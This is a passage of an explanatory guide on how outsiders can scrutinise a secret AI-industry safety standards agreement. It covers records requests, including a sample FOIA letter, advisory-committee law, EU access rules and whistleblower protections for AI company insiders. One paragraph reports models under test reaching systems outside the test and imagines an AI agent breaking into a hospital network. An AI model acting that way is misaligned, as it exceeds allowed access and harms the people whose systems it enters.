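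Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, explains how such a barrier might work. An audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so OpenAI can easily afford one but a start-up may not be able to. The piece contrasts this with legal liability for harm, which grows with what a product does. The objection is weaker if the rules cover only the most capable models, because few start-ups train those. It is stronger if SAFA later lowers its benchmarks, since the newly covered developers would have to follow rules their competitors wrote.

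Some critics belong to neither group. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, would accept rules, but not ones that a few companies write under an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still proposes a structure for safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

All these critics can support publication, though their reasons could differ. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen left- and right-wing organisations asked the White House in September to release its framework for reviewing models. Safety groups want to know whether the reviews are strict enough, while smaller developers want to know what their larger rivals have already read. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*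 that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

A coalition like this may split as soon as the agreement's text is public, so a joint letter should ask only for disclosure and let each member judge the agreement for itself. Before signing, each group should also decide privately whether it would prefer a weak standard to none, because a group that wants strict rules but calls the agreement a "cartel" to get a headline may help defeat the only rules on offer.

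### What the two have in common

Trade talks have a similar imbalance between insiders and outsiders. Companies with billions of dollars at stake can send people to every meeting, while the people who bear the risks have little contact with one another and are busy with other things. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions in backroom meetings. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. This public concern doesn't give people a place in those meetings.

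The language of AI stand

-setting is as hard for outsiders to understand as that of trade policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the Accord's clause about models that access technical systems in unintended ways with incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models under test reached systems outside the test. A campaigner could explain that if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network during a test, nothing in the Accord's four layers of control would require the developer to tell the hospital. MAI campaigners put "expropriation" into plain terms in the same way, and this example needs the same expert checking.

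Finding independent experts may be harder in AI than in trade policy, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer or taken money from its investors. Sacks also attacked the testing organisation METR, which he said was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Whether or not that is fair, campaigners should publish their experts' ties before an opponent does.

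Private rules can also become the basis for law, just as negotiators often reuse wording from one trade agreement in the next. This is already happening in Europe, where private standards organisations write technical rules that have legal status under the EU's AI Act. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found little or no transparency in this work and reported that companies outnumbered independent experts and civil society. A standard deserves scrutiny while it is still voluntary, because legislators may later copy it without debating it again.

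### A reading room for a SAFA draft

Suppose the three sponsors have provisionally agreed on a SAFA draft, with an annex of biological test questions. A legislator's aide wants a reading room for the draft, like those where members of Congress read the TPP and German legislators read TTIP.

The sponsors control the draft, so they are the obvious people to ask for it. One of them might show its copy to outsiders if its confidentiality terms permit. A congressional committee could try to subpoena the text, but that would take political will and perhaps a court fight. The White House could disclose the draft only if it had a copy.

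The most useful readers would be staff of the legislators who are writing AI bills. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* names Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in the House, and John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar in the Senate. A developer outside the group and a few public-interest organisations should also have access; otherwise the room would have the same fault as the White House briefing. All these readers should be free to take notes and consult experts on everything except the annex, which only vetted reviewers should see.

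A trade reading room was useful mainly because some of its readers would later vote on the agreement. SAFA's readers would have no vote, so the best substitute is a right to publish their objections, with a promise from the sponsors to answer them in writing before adopting the rules.

The companies would want something in return, possibly an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the proposal was part of the annual defence bill. Congress could limit the exemption to companies that open their joint rules to outside readers. But the proposal apparently doesn't cover common standards or a slowdown, and OpenAI says it needs no waiver for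 its current talks. Congress would have much more leverage if the companies sought a broader exemption that covered standards or a slowdown. An aide should first check the latest text of the defence bill, because Congress can't bargain with an exemption it has already granted unconditionally.

Legal recognition may be a better incentive. The sponsors would probably like a federal statute to accept SAFA's tests, since otherwise they might have to satisfy two sets of rules. The legislators writing that statute can refuse to mention any standard that their staff couldn't read in draft. They need no new power to do this, and they can tell the sponsors about this condition now.

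### Which tactics still work

| Tactic | Against an agreement among companies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate clauses into specific harms | Usable | The harms are less familiar, so each example needs checking |
| Recruit expert readers | Usable | Many experts have ties to developers and should declare them |
| Publish and annotate a leaked text | Weakened | The text may be obsolete, incomplete or dangerous to publish in full |
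| File a records request | Weakened | It reaches only copies that a public body holds |
| Get legislators access to the draft | Weakened | They have no right to it and must offer or withhold something |
| Organise petitions and protests | Weakened | No ratification vote gives them a target or a date |
| Persuade one party to leave | Weakened | The company that leaves is free of the safety rules too |
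| Complain to an ombudsman | Unavailable against companies | It remains possible where a public body within the ombudsman's remit takes part |
| Defeat ratification | Unavailable | No parliament has to approve the agreement |
| Bring an antitrust complaint or lawsuit | Only against companies | It may stop useful cooperation along with the harmful kind |
| Attach conditions to an antitrust exemption | Only against companies | It works only if the companies want the exemption |
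| Press customers, insurers and investors | Only against companies | They can make it costly to ignore a standard, or to keep it secret |

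## Requesting records when government is involved

Officials who take part in private talks create records that outsiders can request, but a request can't obtain papers that only the companies hold. An official who attends a meeting puts it in a calendar and often takes notes. An agency that funds a project signs a grant or a contract, and one that hosts a meeting sends invitations. If a company emails a draft to an official, the agency has a copy. For example, any emails between SAFA's sponsors and CAISI about dividing up model testing should be in the Commerce Department's files.

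The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including foreigners, request agency records without giving a reason. It covers only records that an agency has made or obtained and still controls. Officials don't have to create a new document to answer a question. A document that a company showed officials on a screen without leaving a copy may never have become an agency record.

### Choosing an agency

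FOIA covers federal departments and agencies, but not Congress, the courts, or the president and his close advisers. Some White House offices are covered, and courts generally decide which by asking whether an office has authority of its own or only advises the president. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over the government's confidential framework for reviewing AI models, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy both count as agencies, even though they belong to the Executive Office of the President. The cyber office itself proposed FOIA rules in March 2026.

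The Super Intelligence Force may fail that test. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993) an appeals court held that a task force of senior officials who advised the president on regulation was not an agency. It is safer to send the request to the agencies where the task force's members have their regular jobs:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director, because Sean Cairncross helps to run the working group on the Accord. It is probably the best source of unclassified papers.
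- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, because Jay Clayton runs the group with him. More of its records will be classified.
- The Commerce Department, because CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but an announcement isn't the contract. The full text of the current, renegotiated versions is a good thing to ask for.
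- The Federal Trade Commission, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force. As Austin points out, his agency is also investigating several of the companies that signed the Accord, so it may withhold some papers to protect the investigation.

An agency may reply that the requested records belong to the White House. A court accepted a similar argument in 2005 about agency staff on loan to Vice President Cheney's energy task force. Sending the same request to several agencies reduces this risk, since they may hold separate copies and answer differently.

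### Filing the request and enforcing the deadlines

A request has to describe the records well enough for an official who knows the subject to find them with reasonable effort. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) is a useful model. On 7 August the non-profit group asked four agencies for the text of the review framework, the names of the companies taking part or invited, and the legal authority for the framework. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also asked for each agency's search terms and a list of the places searched, which can later help show that an agency didn't look hard enough.

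A request for "any records identifying the companies" could cover thousands of emails. Asking instead for "records sufficient to identify the companies" should bring a quicker answer, because an official could stop after finding a list, but the requester would miss the emails that might show how officials chose the companies.

Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that it had filed one request through the FOIA.gov website and emailed the other three. Either way, it is important to keep proof of the date, because the rest of the procedure depends on it:

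1. The agency has 20 working days to say what it will release and what it will withhold. It can take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as when it must consult another agency.
2. A requester can ask for faster treatment, and the agency must answer that request within ten calendar days. The usual ground is an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. It is open only to people whose main work is spreading information, so a journalist is more likely to qualify than a legislator's aide.
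3. The requester can ask the agency to waive its fees because disclosure would serve the public interest. Journalists pay at most for copying.
4. After a refusal, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which then has 20 working days to decide. A good appeal says why an exemption doesn't fit a particular document, or names a place that the agency forgot to search. A federal office, the Office of Government Information Services, also mediates for free.
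5. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in a federal court. A requester whose agency misses the deadline can sue without appealing first.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to enforce its request for faster treatment. The ten-day limit for that request had passed, though the 20 working days were not yet up. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, it wanted the court to order disclosure by 30 September. The legal protections that companies rely on when they share information with GOLD EAGLE were due to expire that day unless Congress renewed them. The court file (case 1:26-cv-03064 in the District of Columbia) is worth reading before making a similar request, since it may contain a ruling or point to records that the agencies have since released.

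### Confidential business information

AI companies are most likely to invoke the fourth of FOIA's nine exemptions. It protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government and that is privileged or confidential.

The leading case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food-stamp payments. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the sales figures. A trial court ordered it to release them, finding that the competitive harm the shops feared was speculative. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the exemption for confidential commercial information doesn't require substantial competitive harm. The Court held that such information is confidential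 at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential. Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* therefore has officials work through up to three questions:

1. Does the company normally keep the information private? If it doesn't, the information is not confidential.
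2. Did the government promise confidentiality, openly or by implication? If it did, the information is confidential.
3. If there was no promise, did the government indicate that it would publish the information? If it did, the company normally can't expect confidentiality. If the government was silent, the company's own practice is enough to make the information confidential.

The Supreme Court's ruling matters less for AI than it might seem to. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that since 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington had protected information that companies gave the government voluntarily, unless they usually published it. The Accord and the CAISI agreements are voluntary, so that court probably would not have applied the stricter test of competitive harm to them even before the ruling.

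Sharing information with a rival doesn't necessarily end its confidentiality either. The guidance cites an earlier Supreme Court ruling that people can speak in confidence even if they know a limited number of others will hear. OpenAI could therefore argue that a document it showed Google at a White House meeting was still confidential.

Requesters have other, stronger arguments. A framework or deadline that officials wrote didn't come from a company, although it may repeat confidential details that did. An agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016 it has had to foresee some harm from disclosure before it uses an exemption. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), an appeals court in New York held that, for this exemption, the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. This restores part of the test that the Supreme Court had removed.

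Given the third question in the guide, outsiders could also ask the task force to announce, before its next meeting with the companies, that it will publish the agenda and any final standards. The companies would then find it hard to claim that they had expected secrecy. The announcement would take officials little effort, and they could still protect test questions and unreleased products.

Before releasing a company's documents, an agency usually asks the company for its views. If the agency overrules the company's objections, the company can sue to block the release. This process can add months to a request.

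### Internal deliberation

The fifth exemption protects, among other things, the advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision. The reason is the one Greenspan gave for closed meetings. The exemption doesn't protect policies the agency has adopted, or facts that can be separated from the advice.

The exemption applies to communications within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the department tried to use it to withhold papers that Native American tribes had sent it about the allocation of scarce water. The Supreme Court rejected this because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. A draft safety rule that Anthropic sends to the cyber office looks similar, since the rule would bind both Anthropic and its competitors. The agency could argue that Anthropic was acting as a neutral consultant, but that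 would be hard to defend. Officials' own notes on the draft probably do qualify as internal.

The White House also has a privilege for communications with the president and his close advisers, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. Cairncross deals with both the president and the companies, so his office might claim this privilege for some of its papers.

### A sample request

The request below, addressed to the Office of the National Cyber Director, concerns the task force's meeting with the companies on 3 December 2026. A requester could adapt it for the other agencies by changing the names.

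> Under the Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. § 552, please send the following records about the meeting of 3 December 2026 between members of the Super Intelligence Force and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also called SpaceX or xAI):
>
> 1. The invitation, the agenda and any list of people invited or present.
> 2. Papers that officials gave to the companies, or that the companies gave to officials, for use at the meeting.
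> 3. Minutes or summaries of the meeting, and the final list of deadlines.
> 4. Records sufficient to show whether the "minimum internal standards" due by 31 January 2027 will be the same for every company, and who will check them.
> 5. The protocol for implementing the Accord that Jay Clayton described on CNBC on 16 October 2026.
>
> Please search the email, calendars, messages and shared files of Sean Cairncross and of the staff who arranged or attended the meeting, from 15 October 2026 to the date of your search. Please use both "AI" and "SI" as search terms.
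>
> This request does not seek classified information, test questions or details of unrepaired security weaknesses. If part of a record is exempt, please release the rest, and identify the exemption and the expected harm for each deletion. Please send item 1 as soon as it is ready.
>
> [Reasons for faster treatment and a fee waiver; name and contact details]

Two of the details come from press reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump had told agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, so a search for "AI" alone could miss the most relevant emails. Clayton's remark is in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), which quotes him as saying that the task force's first meeting had "set out a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord. He may have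 meant an unwritten plan, in which case the agency should reply that it found no such record, which would also be useful to know.

Some of the request will almost certainly fail. The table gives the likely result for each kind of record.

| Record | Likely reply | What a partial release could still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation and attendance list | Mostly released, perhaps without junior staff's names | Who came, who was left out and when planning began |
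| Agenda | Released with some deletions | The subjects discussed and the time given to each |
| Companies' drafts and slides | Mostly refused as confidential business information | Which company sent a draft, on what date and how long it was |
| Officials' briefing notes | Mostly refused as internal deliberation | Titles, dates and factual passages |
| Final deadlines and any protocol | The best chance of full release, unless the White House claims its privilege | Whether the standards are shared, and who checks them |
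| Details of security incidents | Refused as classified, or under another statute | That the meeting covered incidents at all |

Even dates and names can help show who shaped an agreement. If OpenAI sent a draft of the minimum standards a week before the meeting and the final text followed the same headings, a reporter would have good reason to ask whether OpenAI had written the standards. The attendance list could also show whether the companies sent safety researchers or lobbyists. CNA names the companies present but no individuals.

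If the office received the request on Monday 7 December, its 20 working days would end on about 6 January 2027, allowing for the usual holidays, or about 21 January with a ten-day extension. Even an on-time answer would therefore come after the Accord's first deadlines but before those at the end of January. Many agencies take far longer, which is why the requester in the sample asks for the attendance list and agenda first.

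### When advisers must meet in public

FOIA yields documents after a meeting, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 can open the meeting itself. The act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice, and at least one member doesn't work for the federal government. According to the summary of the law in a complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'*, the group then needs a charter, open records and meetings, and a fairly balanced membership. The government must normally announce meetings in advance. It can close a meeting to protect, for instance, classified information or trade secrets, but must explain why in writing.

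A US court has applied open-government laws to an AI body before. In 2018 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for records that would show whether a White House committee on AI intended to follow open-meeting rules (EPIC (2018)). It later sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the commission was subject to FOIA and in 2020 that it was also an advisory committee.

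The Supreme Court had narrowed the law in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The Justice Department regularly asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, to rate possible judges. The Court held that the law didn't apply to the committee, which the association had set up and ran itself, even though the department "used" it in the ordinary sense of the word. The Court thought Congress couldn't have meant to cover every private group an official consults. Lower courts have since asked whether the government actually manages or controls the group.

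A case about Cheney's energy task force limited the law further. The task force's members were all officials, but critics said energy executives had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto, so an executive can attend, speak and hand over a draft without triggering the law.

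Outsiders have occasionally used the rule on balance to win a seat. US trade negotiators take advice from committees of industry representatives, and in 1999 environmental groups sued because the two committees on wood and paper products had no environmental member. A federal judge in Seattle agreed that trade in forest products affects the environment and ordered the government to appoint an environmental member to each committee. The victory was limited because members of trade committees must keep negotiating papers confidential. In 2008 the appeals court for the western states rejected a similar claim by public-health groups, finding that the law gave judges no workable standard for deciding when a trade committee was balanced.

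### Testing the Accord against the advisory committee law

The closest current comparison is Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set it up by memorandum and named Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors. On 2 November 2026 three watchdog groups, including Public Citizen, sued to stop it from meeting until it follows the advisory committee law, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* (2026). They allege that the Pentagon published no charter or meeting notices and chose members with a financial interest in the results, and they want the project's records released. The Pentagon may argue that the law does not apply because MITRE, the research organisation leading the study, runs the panel. Courts have exempted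 some panels that contractors assembled.

Project Meridian has a founding order, named outside members and a duty to make recommendations. The Accord has fewer of these features. Its signatories promised to meet regularly, but to develop standards for their own systems. If they choose the dates, write the agenda and meet without officials, the group looks much like the bar association's committee, and the law probably doesn't apply. Trump's signature on the Accord slightly supports the opposite argument, because it suggests the White House set the group up. The sentence about turning the Accord's measures into law helps a little more, since it gives the companies' standards a possible use in government. Neither seems enough without evidence that officials control the meetings and want the group's advice.

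The law probably doesn't cover the task force either, because the members named so far are officials. At the 3 December meeting, officials and companies discussed how to carry out existing promises, which isn't obviously a request for advice. The case for applying the law would be much stronger if Clayton's working group called regular meetings of the six companies, set the agenda and asked them for a joint recommendation on what the government should require. The sample request could produce evidence of this, so it makes sense to file it before paying a lawyer to argue that the law applies.

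Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The council has outside members and has traditionally worked as an advisory committee, so its meeting notices and draft reports are worth watching. In September, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. If he creates one to advise him and appoints company executives to it, it would be a far better target for records requests than the Accord.

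### The European route

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, including documents that companies have sent them. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. After a refusal, the requester has 15 working days to ask the institution to reconsider. If it refuses again, the requester can go to the EU's General Court within two months or complain to the European Ombudsman.

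An institution must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. It must also protect commercial interests and its own unfinished decisions, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The American exemption for business information has no such balancing test.

Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, twice challenged refusals to release documents about international negotiations. The Commission had withheld some of its ACTA papers, and in 2013 the General Court upheld most of that refusal, annulling it for only a few documents and passages, because negotiators need some discretion while bargaining. She did better against the Council, which had withheld a legal opinion on opening talks with the United States about access to bank-transfer data. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Council had to explain how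 disclosure could specifically and actually do harm, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.

In 2013 the campaign group Access Info Europe won the right to see which governments had proposed changes to a draft EU law. The Council of the EU had released a note on the changes but blacked out the governments' names. The Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the names should be public, because citizens need them to hold their governments to account. Since the case concerned legislation, it is a strong precedent for requests about amendments to the EU's AI Act but a weaker one for requests about talks with companies.

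Officials sometimes say they have no record of an exchange. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the European Commission's refusal to give *The New York Times* the text messages between Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had said it didn't hold the messages, and the court found that it hadn't given a credible explanation of why not. A request about AI rules should therefore mention text messages.

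The best EU body to ask is the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It oversaw the code of practice published in July 2025, which several frontier developers have signed, so its files should include meeting notes and comments from those developers. Earlier requests on the public website AsktheEU.org can show what the Commission has already released and how it names its files.

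A request for drafts of the Paris commitments should go to the French or Dutch government, under that country's law. If the French government doesn't reply within a month, the request counts as refused, and the requester must then go to an independent commission on access to documents before suing.

### Why requests fail

Many requests are too broad. A request for "all records about AI safety agreements" would cover years of email across dozens of offices, and the agency could ask the requester to narrow it or put it at the back of a long queue. Requesters usually get records faster by asking for one meeting's agenda and attendance list, then using the names in them for a second request.

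Other requests go to the wrong body. A letter to the president's chief of staff falls outside FOIA. State agencies are subject to state records laws, whose exceptions can block a request. California's frontier-model statute, for example, exempts the incident reports that developers file from the state's public records law.

Delay is the hardest failure to avoid. Protect Democracy argued that information about the review framework could be out of date within weeks, because officials may apply it to each new model. Requesters can't avoid the delay by asking for a document before it exists. If the companies finish their minimum standards on 31 January 2027 and a campaigner files a request the next day, the ordinary deadline falls on about 2 March, more than two weeks after the task force's 120 days end.

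A campaigner can still save time by requesting the agenda and drafts for each meeting as soon as it is announced, and by giving a legislator the same list of documents. A congressional committee can demand the documents without using FOIA, and its members can question officials in public about a refusal. Journalists can also report the refusal, particularly if the agency has withheld something as harmless as an attendance list.

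## Insiders, leaks and the press

The public learned of the talks on SAFA because people who knew about them spoke to reporters, not through a records request. Insiders can describe or hand over documents that no agency holds, but unlike people who file records requests, they risk losing their jobs and being sued.

### How the 2026 talks became public

The first hints were public. Hassabis published his proposal in July, and in early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had been talking "to some external organizations" about possible standards. His wording was too vague to identify them.

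On 13 September The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a joint standards body. Outsiders now knew who was talking and about what, but not how far the talks had progressed or whether a government would supervise any resulting body.

CNN followed a day later with a story based on its own unnamed sources, which Scripps News ran as *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The sources expected the talks to continue with or without the Trump administration. CNN's story made the first report more credible, although both outlets may have spoken to the same people. The three companies either declined to comment or did not respond.

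OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, when Chris Lehane, its policy chief, discussed them at a briefing in Washington. Reporters could then quote a named executive, but OpenAI released no draft. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to questions that day.

The Information's fuller report of 24 September added the working name, a target date and the plan to go ahead without government oversight. Outsiders could compare this plan with Hassabis's July proposal for a government-overseen body with open-source representatives on its staff. The draft rules, members' voting rights and penalties stayed hidden.

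Outsiders had learned the plan's outline within eleven days of the first hint, but they still did not have its text. It is also unclear whether any source broke a rule. "People familiar with the matter" can include officials, candidates for a post, or executives who want the plan to look inevitable, so it helps to ask who benefits from the disclosure of each detail.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

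In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the threat to the equity and released most former employees from the promise.

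In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Former employees can now criticise developers more freely. The Straits Times reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, echoed him a few days later. Neither needed to disclose a confidential document to give this warning. An employee who hands over a SAFA draft would probably still break a confidentiality agreement, even if they had never promised not to criticise the company.

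Equity also still gives employees a reason to keep quiet. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. It adds that many employees hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing the job could mean leaving the country.

### Which laws protect an insider

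The table compares four laws with the main federal bill. SB 53 is California's frontier-model statute, in force since January 2026.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Does it protect giving a draft to a reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act | No |
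| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, or a serious danger that the company failed to address | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior | No |
| Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 | Employees, contractors and agents | Criminal breaches of antitrust law and related crimes | The federal government or a superior | No |
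| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | A suspected breach of any law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers and contractors, among others | Breaches of the AI Act or EU competition law, among others | The company's own channel or a public authority | Sometimes, usually after a report to an authority |

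SB 53 also forbids contracts, including exit agreements, that prevent these reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which roughly means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Few employees qualify for protection, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. Other employees can rely on an older California law that protects reports of illegal conduct to an agency or a manager.

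Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Another possible route is a draft House bill from Representative Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

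Gitau and colleagues support the Grassley bill but want to amend it. Under the bill, an employee who reports a danger would also have to show that the company had failed "to appropriately respond". The bill doesn't define that phrase, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill covers only breaches of federal law, so it wouldn't protect a report that a developer had broken SB 53. It also leaves out employees of outside testing organisations that have no paid contract with the developer, although they may be the first to see that the developer has misreported a result.

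Proving retaliation is hard under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the federal bill, an employee would only have to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company would then have to justify its decision.

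The antitrust act doesn't cover breaches that are only civil. Prosecutors normally bring criminal charges over price-fixing, bid-rigging or dividing up a market. An employee punished for reporting one of these must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days.

The trade-secret immunity prevents a company from winning a trade-secret claim over a confidential report to an official, but it doesn't stop the company from firing the employee who made it. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements to claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee, and an insider can check for that notice.

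European law gives the most protection to people who go public. Since August 2026 the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a reporting channel for them. A worker can usually go to the press if an authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. The worker can do so sooner if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if a report to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details vary.

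The directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's employees in London. British law protects some disclosures to the press under strict conditions, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed whistleblower protection among the gaps in the country's approach to AI.

### An engineer and a weakened threshold

Suppose SAFA's October draft sets the release threshold at a score of 50% on a biological-risk test, as in the earlier example, and the November draft raises it to 60%. An engineer at a member company in California has seen a message showing that another member's next model scored 56%. She suspects that the drafters raised the threshold so that this model could be released.

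She probably belongs to the group that SB 53 protects if she runs biological tests, but probably not if she builds billing software. Her report must also concern a danger from her own employer's activities, but the model that worries her belongs to a rival. An engineer at the rival would therefore have a stronger claim under SB 53 than she does, unless her own company plans to use the looser limit for a dangerous model.

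She should next compare the draft with her employer's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version and the reasons for it. If the company still promises 50% in public but applies 60%, she can report a breach. If it updates the framework, anyone can see the weaker limit without a leak. Journalists should therefore save copies of the members' frameworks now and compare them with the versions in force after SAFA adopts a standard.

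The antitrust act probably wouldn't help her, because a looser safety limit doesn't look like price-fixing. Her legal position would change if she found that the members had traded the looser limit for a promise to stay out of one another's markets.

The trade-secret immunity could let her show both drafts to a lawyer in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. A bad standard may be legal, so she should describe her concern to the lawyer before copying any document. She can also ask independent experts a technical question through Third Opinion, an anonymous service of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, as long as she leaves out confidential details.

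The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. If the engineer worked in Paris and had reasonable grounds to think the looser limit would lead her employer to break the Act, she could report to the AI Office and might later be able to go to the press. In California, none of the American laws in the table would protect her if she gave the November draft to a reporter now. She would be safer reporting to the state attorney general, if her concern fits SB 53, and letting journalists work from public documents.

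### Handling a leaked draft

If a reporter receives the November draft anyway, the publisher is in a safer legal position than the source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegal recording about a matter of public concern, because he had no part in making it. A California appeals court held in 2006 that Apple couldn't force websites to name the people who had leaked its product plans. Neither ruling protects someone who helps a source break into a computer. Campaigners may need a lawyer's advice on whether the rules that protect journalists' sources also cover them.

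1. Authenticate the draft. A language model can produce a convincing fake in minutes, so correct jargon proves little. Ask a second person with access to confirm specific passages, and check names and meeting dates against other evidence. Don't paste the text into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because that would send it to one of SAFA's sponsors. The sponsors may also have given each recipient slightly different wording to trace leaks, so don't post the original file.

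2. Date it. Record when the source obtained the draft as well as the date on its cover, and ask whether a later version exists. The date in a computer file may only be the date on which someone copied it.

3. Seek comment from every company that the story mentions. First settle with the source how much the questions can reveal. Ask each company whether the 60% limit is still in the text, who proposed it and why. Two working days is a reasonable minimum for a story that isn't urgent.

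4. Remove dangerous detail with the help of a specialist who doesn't work for a member. The 60% limit should stay in the story, but any test questions should come out.

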